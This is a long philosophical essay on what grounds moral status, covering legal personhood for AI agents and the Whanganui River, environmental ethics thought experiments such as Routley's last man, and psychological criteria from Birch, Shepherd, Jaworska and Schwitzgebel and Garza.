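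Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself. If nobody defends the ship, the court can sell it and pay the claimants. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no human to hold responsible, but a court that could treat the agent as a person could seize its funds or shut down its software.

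Leibo and colleagues use a different example for the rights in the bundle. In 2017, after more than a century of struggle, New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor. The law recognises that the river has shaped the people's lives and identity and that they owe it care in return, but it does not describe the river as conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community might one day feel the same way about an AI system that had taught its children and preserved its language for generations.

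These arrangements may be sensible, but they do not show that the ship or the AI agent has moral status. Courts personify ships for the sake of the people ships injure, and nobody thinks a judge wrongs a ship by selling it. The case for the river is stronger, because its guardians act on its behalf, but an outsider could support the law purely out of respect for the Māori.

Leibo and colleagues would reject this way of sorting the cases. They think the contrast between legal persons, whom communities create, and natural persons, whom communities merely recognise, is largely left over from the search for essences. In their view, someone who calls an AI system a person is making an emphatic political claim that certain obligations should take priority.

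The difficulty with the pragmatic view is that a status is useful only if it is useful to someone. Slavery was useful to slaveholders, and explaining why that did not justify it requires saying that the slaves' lives counted too. If their lives counted only because counting them was useful, the same difficulty arises. The pragmatic view works well for deciding how to distribute liability among beings whose importance nobody doubts, but it is much less suited to deciding whose good should count when a society works out what is useful.

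### Persons who may feel nothing

In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar also want to avoid waiting for a theory of consciousness, but they do not leave personhood to social negotiation. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full and equal member of society needs two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth doing in life. Rawls's definition does not mention sentience, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires it, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle share the moral status of human beings.

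They don't think present systems have these powers, and they think developers would probably have to build them into future systems deliberately. The powers also have to last, because a person exercises them over a whole life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

These grounds are psychological. A being with the two powers understands principles, acts for reasons and reconsiders its aims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves attribute human dignity to our "higher cognitive faculties". As with Mogensen's Artemis, accepting such a being as a person would not support the moral status of oaks or rivers.

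Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument has a social element, because Rawls designed his conception of the person for citizens who disagree about religion and metaphysics. They think that adding a requirement of sentience would impose one side's answer to a question on which reasonable people differ. This gives a liberal state a reason to adopt the criterion, but whether a particular system meets it still depends on what the system can do, not on whether a community has accepted it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively conclude that systems that meet it would be persons, but that people would have to rethink what different kinds of persons owe one another, since an artificial person might differ from a human in what counts as its survival and in its motives for cooperating.

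### What people say about harming AI systems

If moral status depended on social responses, surveys could help to establish who has it. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 online participants to read descriptions of AI systems and judge how morally wrong it would be to harm them. The descriptions in this *conjoint* experiment differed in several features at once, so that the researchers could estimate how much each one contributed. All 11 features made harming the AI seem more wrong. Among those with the largest effects were a human-like physical body and the features the researchers group as prosociality: expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating, and making moral judgements. Ladak and colleagues suggest that because people often find AI threatening, they may give the highest consideration only to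 systems that seem to mean well.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, count this result as direct support for their proposal to base moral consideration for AI on relationships and interaction instead of proven consciousness. They take it to show that the public already reasons this way. But participants may have thought it worse to harm an AI that expresses emotions because they took the expression as a sign that it has them. If so, participants were applying the properties approach on weak evidence. The experiment measured how wrong they thought the harm would be, but not their reasons for thinking so.

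Even a clear finding that people care about relationships for their own sake would describe people's attitudes without establishing which beings have moral status. People readily attribute minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and nearly all of them described the shapes as living beings, mostly as persons. Someone who thinks that attributions settle moral status would also have to accept that the status of AI systems, or of refugees, would fall if people stopped caring about them.

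Philosophers also rely on attributions of moral status when they ask whether it seems wrong to fell the last oak or to beat a wild bird to death in secret. Such judgements provide some evidence if they are based on features that could plausibly matter. The effect of a human-like body on these judgements is a reason for caution. If a company moved the same software from a data centre into a robot with arms and a face, many people would think it worse to harm the system, even if the move did not change what it could feel, want or understand.

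## Ecosystems, species and objects that have no welfare

The secret felling of the last oak resembles a famous thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the surname Sylvan. In 1973 he imagined the last man to survive the collapse of the world. Before he dies, this man destroys every living thing he can, painlessly if need be. No other human beings are left for him to harm, and nobody will ever miss what he destroyed. Routley thought the man still acts wrongly. Basl's last woman, who may destroy her artifacts, is a variation on this case.

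Environmental philosophers often use the last man thought experiment to argue that forests, species and ecosystems matter for their own sake. Taylor's biocentrism bases moral status on the good of individual organisms, so it does not extend to these wholes. Other philosophers have proposed grounds for moral status that do not require a thing to have a good of its own. A thing might matter because nobody designed it for a purpose, because humans have not altered it, because it is a beautiful and stable community, or because it is an object made of information. A mountain could have moral status on some of these grounds.

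### What the last man does wrong

Lamb (2018) explains in *The Last Man* that Routley's original target was narrower than many later writers suggest. Routley was attacking the principle that people may do as they wish as long as they harm no one else and do themselves no irreparable harm. The last man meets both conditions, so if he acts wrongly, the principle is false. The 1973 paper never mentions *intrinsic value*, the value a thing has as an end and not just as a means. Routley and Val Routley added in 1980 that the last man destroys things of value.

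The original case includes animals, and many sentientists think even painless killing can wrong an animal, so they can condemn the last man without caring about plants. The blog post *The Last Man* (2010) has a better version, in which only plants, microbes and invertebrates will outlive the last person, who thinks it would be fun to destroy the last redwood. Since some invertebrates may be sentient, leaving them out as well is safer.

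Many people still think it would be wrong to destroy the tree. Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, warns against relying on this reaction. Some of his students do not share it. Readers may also be unable to set aside future generations, even though the story excludes them. Someone can also feel that it is wrong to take an old car apart, yet find the feeling ridiculous on reflection.

Suppose the reaction is correct. There are at least three explanations:

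- The redwood has moral status, and the last person wrongs it.
- The world is better with the redwood in it, though not better for anyone. The tree then has *value that belongs to no one*.
- The act shows a vice, such as wanton destructiveness.

### Changing the case

Routley tried to rule out bad motives with a second case. A large population learns that radiation has made everyone sterile. These last people humanely kill the wild animals and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to distract themselves from worrying about extinction. Routley thought they still behave badly. Callicott later retold the story with people who act out of bitterness, which, as Lamb points out, defeats its purpose. But the judgment that they behave badly is also less firm in Routley's version, because the last people now have something to gain.

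A better version of the case has no destructive act. Suppose lightning sets the redwood on fire, and the last person could put the fire out by pressing a button. If she has a reason to press it, the reason cannot be that burning the tree would be vicious, since she is not burning it. Saying that it would be callous to ignore the fire assumes that the tree matters in some way, because callousness is a failure to respond to something that matters.

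In another version of the case, if the last person fells the redwood, an equally magnificent one will grow in its place. Killing a man would wrong him even if an equally happy man took his place. So if replacing the redwood removes the objection to felling it, the tree had value but no moral status.

The table shows what each explanation implies when it is the only one at work.

| Change to the case | Moral status | Value that belongs to no one | Vice |
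|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning starts the fire, and the last person can easily put it out | She should do so for the tree's sake | She should do so because the world would be better | She has no reason to, unless ignoring the fire is a vice |
| An equally fine tree will replace the one she fells | Felling it still wrongs the tree | Nothing is wrong, unless the original is irreplaceable | It depends on her motive |
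| The last living thing is a film of algae | Destroying it is just as wrong, if the algae have the same status | Destroying it is less bad, if the value lies in beauty or grandeur | It is just as bad, if the motive is the same |
| She burns Picasso's *Guernica* instead | She does not wrong the painting | The world is worse | It is just as bad, if the motive is the same |

The last two rows count most against moral status. Most people would probably care much less about the algae than about the redwood, but a person's moral status does not depend on looks. Altshuler notes that defacing *Guernica* also seems objectionable, though hardly anyone thinks a painting can be a victim. Impersonal value, which is not value for anyone, explains both the greater concern for the redwood and the objection to defacing the painting.

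Vice may still explain part of what is wrong with destroying the redwood for fun. Thomas Hill, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, made this approach popular in 1983 by asking what sort of person would destroy nature. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it leads people to treat one another worse, but that explanation does not work here because there is nobody left to mistreat. A defender of Hill's approach can say that destructiveness is bad in itself, but must then explain why. Altshuler finds it hard to show that caring about distant forests makes a city dweller's life better, since it also gives her more to worry about. He also doubts appeals to gratitude, because gratitude depends partly on the helper's motives and nature has none. People feel less grateful to a friend who helped them move house, for example, if they learn that he had an ulterior motive.

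Svoboda, in *Duties Regarding Nature*, uses Kant's ethics to defend strong duties about how we treat nature, including reasons to promote the flourishing of nonhuman things even when this does not benefit humans. He denies that we owe any of these duties *to* nature. His view shows that someone can condemn the last person without granting the redwood moral status.

### Whether value needs a valuer

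Some philosophers doubt that anything can have value in a world without minds. Moore's beautiful, unseen world is the best-known example of value that belongs to no one, but Lamb reports that by 1912 Moore had come to think nothing could be good in itself unless it included some feeling or other form of consciousness.

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley reject a common argument for limiting value to what serves people. According to this argument, values depend on the preferences of valuers, those preferences depend on the valuers' interests, and valuers are persons, so values depend on the interests of persons. The second premise looks false, because a dying woman can want a forest to survive her even though she will gain nothing from it.

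Robert Elliot, an Australian environmental philosopher, suggested that a thing can have value if somebody values it at some time, even if that person is dead when the thing exists. The last redwood could then be valuable after the last person's death because people today care whether it survives. Its value would depend on human attitudes but not on human interests, and it would not follow that anyone owes the tree anything.

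### Valuing a painting without owing it anything

Someone who values *Guernica* in itself wants it to exist and to be in good condition, whatever it would sell for. The philosopher Stanley Benn imagined that all persons were certain to die next Christmas Day. He thought that anyone who cared about art would also regret it if some outstanding works perished at the same time. That regret seems reasonable, but it is about the loss of the works, not about an injustice to them.

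H. J. McCloskey, another Australian philosopher, wrote that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that it would not be a duty *to* the painting. He relied on how people talk about duties, which is weak evidence. In the same passage he said that people would be disinclined to describe a duty to feed a cat as a duty to the cat, but many people now would describe it that way.

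One reason to treat a cat differently from a painting is that a hungry cat is worse off, so someone can feed it for its own sake. A conservator who removes yellow varnish from a painting makes it a better painting, judged by what the artist made and what is worth looking at, but does not make the painting itself better off. Anyone who claims that we owe something to an ecosystem has to explain how an act could wrong the ecosystem and not just make it less valuable.

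### Having no purpose and being natural

Brennan's *The Moral Standing of Natural Objects* (1984) argues that even nonliving things should have significant moral status, because nobody designed natural objects to fulfil a purpose. Human beings have no built-in function either, which seems to be one reason not to treat them as mere tools. According to Peped's *Extract 1*, a teaching text on environmental ethics, Brennan extends this reasoning to ecosystems. The philosopher Eric Katz goes further and calls nature as a whole an "autonomous subject" that people must not use merely as a means.

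The fact that nobody designed a mountain does not give anyone a reason to act for its sake. It only means that we cannot criticise the mountain for failing to serve its purpose. A heap of gravel left by a landslide has no purpose either. Design also seems irrelevant to the status of people. If parents conceive a child so that she can donate bone marrow to her brother, she matters as much as any other child. Katz's word "autonomous" does not help, because a forest is autonomous only in the sense that nobody controls it, whereas Mogensen's Artemis judges what is worth doing and acts on her judgments.

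Elliot grounds value in *naturalness*, meaning that humans have not altered a thing. *"Faking Nature" Revisited* describes how he compares restored landscapes to forged paintings. If a mining company put back every dune and shrub, Elliot thinks the result would lack the value of the original, even if it looked the same, because it would have the wrong history. The comparison helps explain why an untouched valley might be irreplaceable. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, takes up Christine Korsgaard's point that whether we value something as an end is a separate question from whether its value comes from the thing alone. So we can value the valley as an end partly because of its history.

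But the comparison with art is a poor argument for moral status, since forging a painting does not wrong the original. A child conceived in a laboratory has the same status as any other child. Smallpox was natural, but that gave nobody even a slight reason to spare it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that these theories give no guidance about conflicts between things with moral status.

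### The land as a community

Aldo Leopold, an American forester, proposed a *land ethic* in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) recounts that he judged actions by whether they help keep the "biotic community" whole, stable and beautiful. This community includes soil and water as well as plants and animals. Leopold left no systematic theory to support this principle, and Callicott tried to supply one.

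In an influential 1980 paper, Callicott judged individual organisms largely by what they contribute to the community. This view explains why wardens may shoot deer that are stripping a hillside of young trees, but it would also seem to justify shooting people, who do far more damage than deer. Tom Regan called such views "environmental fascism". Callicott later replied that people belong to several communities and that duties to family and to other humans usually come first. His reply avoids justifying the shooting of people, but it bases our duties on membership in a shared community, so it is unclear why an outsider, such as a visiting Martian, should care about the land.

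The land ethic would support moral status more directly if ecosystems had a good of their own. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson thinks that both ecosystems and species do. But when a pond slowly fills with silt and becomes a marsh and then a wood, the change is bad for the fish and good for the alders. Whether it is bad for the ecosystem depends on whether we say the pond has died or developed, and nothing about the place seems to settle this. An oak is different because it repairs itself and resists becoming something else, whereas much of an ecosystem's stability is a by-product of individual organisms surviving and reproducing.

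Species raise a similar problem. Holmes Rolston argued that it would be wrong to exterminate a rare butterfly just to raise the price of specimens that collectors already own. He thinks a species usually matters more than its individual members, because its extinction ends a line of genetic possibilities. That loss to the world is a strong reason to protect the butterfly, but it does not show that the species, as distinct from the individual butterflies, is a victim.

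### Information objects

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, proposed the most inclusive ground for moral status. He argued from the late 1990s that we can describe anything that exists as an *information object*, roughly a structured bundle of data and operations, and that every such object has some minimal value in itself, which other considerations can easily override. He calls the destruction or corruption of information objects "entropy", a different concept from entropy in physics, and considers it the basic evil.

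Floridi's example is a boy who throws stones at the windscreens of abandoned cars in a dump. Nobody owns the cars or will ever use them, yet most people think the boy should find another game. The example is like the last-person case, but with abandoned cars instead of forests, and the same alternative explanations of the intuition are available. For instance, the boy may be developing a bad habit. If the cars are about to be crushed anyway, it is hard to believe that he wrongs each windscreen by breaking it.

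The theory also makes moral status depend on how we describe things. A sandcastle can be described as one object, a million grains or part of a beach, and the tide destroys the castle but not the sand. Floridi can specify a level of description for each purpose, but then the purpose seems to determine what counts as destruction. He avoids Basl's dilemma by accepting that toasters have moral status, but moral status then almost never affects what anyone should do.

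### Whether people see minds in nature

*Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston and colleagues, 2016) presents a psychological scale that measures how widely people extend moral concern. Participants say how much concern various people, animals, plants and places deserve. Their scores predicted whether they were willing to sacrifice their own lives to save others, including animals and plants. The Vegan Society reports the average ranking: family and friends, members of one's own group, outsiders, highly sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals, and finally plants.

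A forest ranks above some animals, which is surprising if people give concern only to things they think have minds, though a single plant comes last. Faunalytics' *Moral Expansiveness* also describes a study that found no association between participants' willingness to sacrifice themselves and how much experience they attributed to others. But these results do not show that people think ecosystems matter for their own sake. Someone might rank a forest highly because many animals live there, or because people need it.

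Perceiving a mind in something does seem to have some influence on how much people value it. In 2021, Joshua Rottman, Charlie Crimston and Stylianos Syropoulos reported three studies with 985 participants, more than a third of whom valued animals and nature above people from marginalised or stigmatised groups. These participants tended to attribute relatively more mental capacity to animals, and less to the people, than the other participants did. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, extended this research beyond the United States with surveys of 7,443 students and 640,178 members of the general public. However, the 2021 finding about minds concerned animals, so it does not explain why people value rivers and mountains.

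Beauty is part of the reason people give moral standing to things that have no welfare. Christoph Klebl and colleagues found that people give higher moral standing to beautiful people, animals, landscapes and buildings (reported in Ellwood, 2021). The researchers suggest that this is because beautiful things seem purer. So people can give standing to a landscape without imagining that it has a mind. But the same tendency favours handsome people over plain ones, which is a good reason not to treat it as a guide to moral status.

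### A river with legal rights

Legal recognition is not a reliable guide to moral status either. In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that natural objects should have standing in court. The Supreme Court narrowly ruled that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could not sue to stop a Disney resort in a Californian valley, because it had not shown that the resort would injure the club or its members. Under Stone's proposal, the club could have sued on the valley's behalf. Feinberg's argument about interests was partly a reply to Stone. But a legislature can tell a guardian what to protect without deciding whether the valley has interests.

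A New Zealand law makes the Whanganui River a legal person and treats it, from the mountains to the sea, as a single living whole. Two people act on its behalf, one chosen by the Crown and one by the tribes with interests in the river.

People can support this arrangement for different reasons. Some may think the government owed the Whanganui tribes redress, since the law was part of a settlement of their historical claims against the Crown. Others may support it because a guardian can act against pollution before it injures anyone in particular. Many Whanganui Māori see the river as their ancestor and themselves as inseparable from it, which is closer to a relational ground for moral status than to Katz's ground, independence from human beings. Someone else might think the river matters for its own sake, whoever lives beside it.

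Suppose a factory poisons a stretch of the river and a court orders it to pay for the clean-up. The payment could compensate the tribes, preserve something of value or make amends to the river. The clean-up would be the same in each case, so the judge would not have to decide whether the factory had wronged the river.

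## Defending psychological grounds while leaving the question open

Like the judge in the river case, someone who campaigns for fishing crews to kill their catch quickly can leave part of the dispute about moral status open. Her argument depends on whether fish can suffer and whether their suffering matters. She may have no view about whether oaks have moral status, and having to refute Taylor before anyone listened to her about fish would be an unwelcome burden.

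She needs a claim about minds that is *neutral*, meaning that it is true whether or not moral status also has non-psychological grounds. Sentientism is not neutral, because it denies moral status to everything that cannot feel. Philosophers have found at least four weaker things to say:

1. Some psychological feature is enough for moral status, whatever else may also be enough. Agnieszka Jaworska makes a claim of this kind about the capacity to care.
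2. The interests of conscious beings come before those of similar beings without consciousness, if the latter have interests at all. This is the view of Birch (2022), a philosopher who works on animal sentience.
3. A mind is necessary for one form of value or welfare, though there may be other forms. Shepherd and Chalmers both leave room for this.
4. Some non-psychological features are irrelevant to moral status, but not all of them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, exclude bodies and species but keep social relationships.

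### When one feature is enough

Jaworska argued in 2007 that a being has full moral status if it can care about something. Caring is more than wanting, in that a girl who cares about her father is happy when things go well for him and sad when he suffers. Small children can care in this way, and so can people with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer reflect on their values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Jaworska treats this capacity as sufficient for full moral status but perhaps not necessary. An embryo, or a newborn who cannot yet care about anyone, might have full status on another ground.

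One objection in the encyclopedia is that theories of this kind do not account for infants, whose status might turn out to be no higher than that of dogs or rabbits. This is a fair criticism of a theory meant to cover everyone. It matters less to a nurse deciding whether she may ignore the wishes of a man with dementia who still loves his wife. If caring is enough for full status, he has it, and she does not need to settle the status of infants to know that.

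People also have more reason to be sure of sentientism's claim that sentience is sufficient for moral status than of its claim that sentience is necessary. Chalmers is confident that the capacity for pleasure and suffering is sufficient, but he only leans towards thinking that some kind of consciousness is necessary, and he accepts that one could reasonably deny this.

A claim about what is enough for moral status can also support public policy. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews three recent books on who counts morally, including Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Birch's first principle is that people ought "at minimum" to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings. He defines suffering as gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if people take too few precautions against it. A government could accept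 this duty without taking a position on whether felling an oak wrongs the oak.

The fishing campaigner can rely on a principle like Birch's, but she can't use it to work out how much fish matter. If killing fish quickly doubles their price, she needs to show not only that fish have some moral status, but that their suffering is bad enough to justify the expense.

Sufficiency claims allow for additional grounds of moral status, but they conflict with any theory that makes a non-psychological feature *necessary*. For instance, Benn's requirement that a being be human conflicts with Jaworska's claim in the case of an alien who cares about her children. On the stronger reading of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's view, no capacity confers moral status until a community responds to the being that has it.

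Panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, poses another risk. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if panpsychism is true and some things lack moral status, then consciousness is not enough for moral status. It is safer to claim that suffering or caring is enough, since a panpsychist need not think that stones suffer.

### Priority for the conscious

Birch wants a principle that people with very different moral theories can accept. He leaves open whether plants, fetuses that are not yet conscious, and patients who will never regain consciousness have moral status. Under his *higher priority principle*, interests that register in a being's conscious experience "deserve higher moral priority than those of a behaviourally similar but non-conscious being".

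Birch arrives at the word "register" by rejecting two simpler proposals. One is that a being has the stronger claim if it represents things as good or bad, consciously or not. There is some evidence that people do this unconsciously: in one experiment, larger sums of money motivated participants more than smaller sums did, even when the amounts were shown subliminally. But a reinforcement learning algorithm, a program that adjusts its behaviour to get a higher score, also represents value, and Birch thinks we would still want to know whether it feels anything.

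The other proposal is that consciousness of any kind gives a being the stronger claim. Birch doubts this because an imaginary animal whose only experience is something like white noise hardly seems to deserve priority over a similar animal with no experience. Vulcans never feel pleasure or pain, but they do seem to deserve priority because they are aware of whether their projects are succeeding. Birch concludes that a being's interests deserve priority if it experiences in some way how those interests are faring.

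The principle does not specify how large the priority is. It might be *lexical*, so that the interests of any number of unconscious beings could never outweigh those of one conscious being. Or it might be a finite multiplier. If the multiplier were 1,000, one conscious being's interest would outweigh the equally strong interests of 999 unconscious beings but not those of 1,001. The principle is also compatible with the view that unconscious beings have no morally significant interests.

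The principle implies that a conscious fish has moral status. Its interests deserve more weight than those of a similar fish without consciousness, so they must have some weight even if the other fish's have none. But the principle does not rank the fish above an oak, because Birch compares only beings that behave alike, to isolate the difference that consciousness makes. Ranking the fish higher requires the further claim that no other difference between them favours the oak. That is easy to believe about a sapling, but some people would find it harder to believe about a thousand-year-old tree.

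Even so, the principle is enough for Birch's purposes. In a study he describes, a researcher injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses groomed the injured spot, stopped when they received a local anaesthetic, and came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. They evidently represent the injury as bad. If the principle is right, it is morally important whether they also feel it, even if an octopus that felt nothing would have some claim on us too. Birch then argues that, on a popular materialist theory, there may be no fact of the matter about whether octopuses, fish and birds are conscious. There would then be no fact about whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

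Shepherd asks why the registration has to be conscious, since a zombie would also keep track of whether its plans were succeeding. Birch leaves the question open and allows that there may be no deeper explanation. Someone who thinks a zombie's plans matter as much as a human's will therefore reject the principle, even if she agrees that moral status depends entirely on minds.

### Patients who will never wake

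Birch also says that a conscious patient's interests should come before those of a permanently unconscious patient when we must choose between them. Frantz, Rego and Barbas hold that human beings keep the same dignity until they die. If equal dignity means that comparable needs have an equal claim, they cannot accept Birch's view. When two patients need the same feeding tube and the hospital has only one, fairness might require a coin toss.

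Many people who believe in equal dignity would still give the tube to the conscious patient, because she will feel thirsty without it and the other patient will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that killing is equally wrong however much the victim loses, but that the size of the loss may affect whom we should save. A believer in equal dignity can therefore agree with Birch that the conscious patient should get the tube, but on the grounds that she has more at stake, rather than that her interests have special priority.

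The two explanations lead to different decisions in another case. A nurse can either clear the airway of an unconscious patient, who will otherwise die, or take water to a conscious patient, who will otherwise be thirsty for an hour. If the patients have equal status, and if staying alive is good for the unconscious one, the nurse should clear the airway. If the conscious patient has lexical priority, she should fetch the water. If the priority is a multiplier, her decision depends on its size.

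Birch's principle therefore leaves open whether the unconscious patient has moral status, but it implies that her interests count for less than a conscious patient's. It conflicts with Taylor's biocentrism for the same reason. If a few oaks turned out to be conscious, Birch would put their interests first, while Taylor would say that all oaks have equal worth.

Birch could avoid these conflicts by claiming only that conscious beings have extra interests, such as an interest in not feeling thirsty. Nearly everyone already accepts that. But this weaker claim would not give a conscious patient's interest in food precedence over an unconscious patient's, which the principle was supposed to do.

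### One kind of value among several

Shepherd uses the term *psychological intrinsic value* for the value that a mental life has in itself. He distinguishes it from well-being and moral status, and leaves open how the three are related. For example, scientists might one day grow a small piece of brain tissue that has vivid visual experiences and nothing else. Someone could think the world is better for containing these experiences, yet deny that the tissue has any well-being or moral status.

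In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Shepherd first asks what is valuable in a life and then what that implies about moral status. He explains this choice by noting that many philosophers start by assuming that healthy adult humans have moral status, then look for the feature responsible, and have not agreed on what it is. Their proposals include self-consciousness, the capacity to suffer and the genes for moral agency. Shepherd calls his account a fragment because it covers only the value in mental lives, and he leaves open whether anything else could ground moral status.

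On this partial account, a mental life has value in itself only if it includes conscious experiences with some feeling in them, such as boredom, frustration or the pleasantness of a memory. How much value it can have depends roughly on how rich its experiences can be. Richness covers how many kinds of experience the being can have, how many it can combine at one time, and how well they make sense together over time. If a dog can smell a stranger, feel afraid and take comfort from its owner's hand all at once, its life can contain more value than that of an animal that has such experiences only one at a time.

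This account can help someone choose between animals. Shepherd cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that spiders may perceive a great deal but have little motivating feeling, while the opposite may be true of slugs and snails. If so, there is a case for protecting the snails first. But the account cannot help a planner choose between the snails and an ancient oak. The oak obviously lacks the kind of value that mental lives have, but the account leaves open whether it has value of another kind.

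Chalmers similarly restricts his claim by allowing that forests might have a partial welfare that is not anything to them. Consciousness would then be necessary only for welfare that is something *to* the thing that has it, and for the moral status that goes with that welfare. This makes his view nearly true by definition, since hardly anyone would say that a thing could have this kind of welfare if there were nothing it was like to be that thing.

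### Why two forms and not one

Anyone who takes this third option needs a reason to think that there really are two forms of welfare or moral status. Otherwise, people could rescue any false generalisation in the same way. For example, someone who believes that only mammals feel pain, and then learns that octopuses feel it too, cannot save the belief by claiming that mammals have a special form of pain.

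Two well-known theories show what a good reason would look like. Warren Quinn, whose distinction Mogensen used in discussing Artemis, separated concern for a being's welfare from respect for its authority over its own life. McMahan's theory has two tiers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beings in his higher tier are protected from being killed even when killing them would produce the best result overall. On McMahan's view, we should treat beings in the lower tier in whatever way produces the best overall result, counting their own good.

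In both theories, the two parts require different conduct. If a dog belongs in McMahan's lower tier, a vet might be allowed to kill it painlessly when its organs would save five other dogs, whereas a surgeon may not do the same to a patient. A patient can also consent to a risky operation, which changes what the surgeon may do, but a chicken has no such authority. In Quinn's theory, a being can also have either part without the other, since a chicken has a welfare but no authority over its life, and Artemis has that authority without a welfare.

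Differences like these are harder to find between dogs and oaks. If an oak's moral status gives people a reason to promote its good, they have reason to treat it much as they would a dog, except that they would water it instead of feeding it. The only remaining difference is that nothing matters to the oak. Sentientists already take this difference to show that the oak has no moral status, rather than a different form of it.

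A defender could do better by saying that people owe plants restraint but never help, which would be a recognisable second form of moral status. The Swiss committee agreed that nobody should destroy plants without a reason, and hardly anyone believes that people ought to carry water to wild trees in every drought. But the defender would have to explain why lacking a mind removes the reasons to help a thing but leaves the reasons not to harm it.

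### Ruling out bodies and species

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that some possible AI systems would deserve the same moral consideration as human beings. Their premises are that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant respect, and that some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any such respect. The argument fails if being human or being made of flesh is relevant, but it can still succeed if social relationships are relevant, because an AI system could have those too.

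They therefore defend the *psycho-social view*, on which only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. The psychological properties can be past, future or merely possible, such as the suffering someone would have felt if things had gone differently. The social ones include being someone's parent, a citizen or a member of a community, whether or not the people involved appreciate these facts. A being's body and species matter only through their effects on its psychology and relationships.

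This view rules out biocentrism but is compatible with Kittay's theory. An oak on an island that nobody has ever visited has no psychological or social properties, so on this view it has no moral status. A healthy embryo has a psychological future, which might count towards moral status. The view may also allow the Whanganui River to have moral status, if being regarded as an ancestor is a social relationship.

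One of the two reasons Schwitzgebel and Garza give for the view is that no influential modern secular theory allows two beings to differ in moral status without differing in some psychological or social respect. Taylor's biocentrism seems to be a counterexample, since it gives inherent worth to an oak on an unvisited island and none to the boulder next to it.

Their other reason, an appeal to science fiction, is more persuasive. They imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains or were built as infants from raw materials, and neither they nor their friends know. It would be a cruel mistake to lower these people's moral status when the truth came out. But all of them have complete human minds, so the example shows at most that biology makes no further difference to the moral status of beings with minds like ours. It leaves open whether being alive makes a difference to the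 moral status of a thing without a mind.

Schwitzgebel and Garza may not need to deny that non-psychological features can give a being moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two conceptions of degrees of moral status. On a *threshold* conception, a being with one feature that is sufficient for full status gains nothing from having a second. On a *scalar* conception, features can add up, so a woman who is both rational and human might have a higher status than an equally rational machine. The conclusion that an AI with a mind like ours would have the same moral status as us follows if such a mind is enough for full status and nothing raises a being above that level. Someone who accepts both claims can still think that being alive gives an oak some moral status, but would have to explain why extra features stop counting at the threshold.

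The table compares the four options with full sentientism.

| Claim | Does a fish count? | Can it exclude an oak or an embryo? | Does it put one being before another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature is enough (Jaworska on caring) | Yes, if fish have the feature. Suffering is a better candidate than caring | No | Not without a further claim about degrees of status |
| Conscious interests come first (Birch) | Yes, if its interests register in its experience | No | Yes, if the two behave alike and only one is conscious |
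| A mind is necessary for one form of value or welfare (Shepherd, Chalmers) | Yes, in that form, if it has the right experiences | Only from that form | Only within that form |
| Only psychological and social features matter (Schwitzgebel and Garza) | Not without a further claim about which of these features are enough | It excludes an oak with no social ties, but not an embryo | No, but it stops biology from breaking a tie |
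| All and only sentient beings have moral status | Yes, if it is sentient | Yes, unless future sentience counts | No |

### Including a being and excluding one

An argument that a being has moral status usually needs to show only that the being meets one sufficient condition. If suffering is enough for moral status and crabs suffer, then crabs have moral status, whatever else has it. An argument that a being lacks moral status needs to show more, because a being that fails one sufficient condition may meet another.

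In the debate over abortion, David Boonin argues that having a future like ours, along with conscious desires that can be satisfied only by surviving, is sufficient for full moral status. Most two-year-olds meet this condition, but early fetuses don't, because they have no desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account as excluding early fetuses from full moral status. If the condition is only sufficient, however, a fetus that fails it could still qualify on some other ground. The condition can still weaken the case for the fetus's full moral status. If it fully explains why it is wrong to kill a child, we no longer need an explanation that also applies to fetuses, such as one based on a valuable future alone.

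People who want to deny moral status to a particular being can argue that none of its features confers it, without proving that sentience is necessary in every case. A week-old embryo, for example, is alive and human, has the potential to become a person, and may have parents who already love it. If the psycho-social view is true, being alive and being human are not enough in themselves for moral status. Someone who relied on that view would still have to argue that neither the embryo's potential nor its parents' love confers moral status.

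The premise about similar mental capacities in the argument from marginal cases rules out any ground of *full* moral status that a severely disabled child has and a dog lacks, even though the argument seems to be one for including animals. A neutral version would claim only that the child's capacity to suffer is enough to make it wrong to hurt her for a trivial reason, and that the same is true of a dog because it has the same capacity. Someone who thinks that being human gives the child a further claim can accept every step. The conclusion would still imply that some of what people do to animals is wrong, but it would not show that a painful medical experiment on a dog is as wrong as the same experiment on the child.

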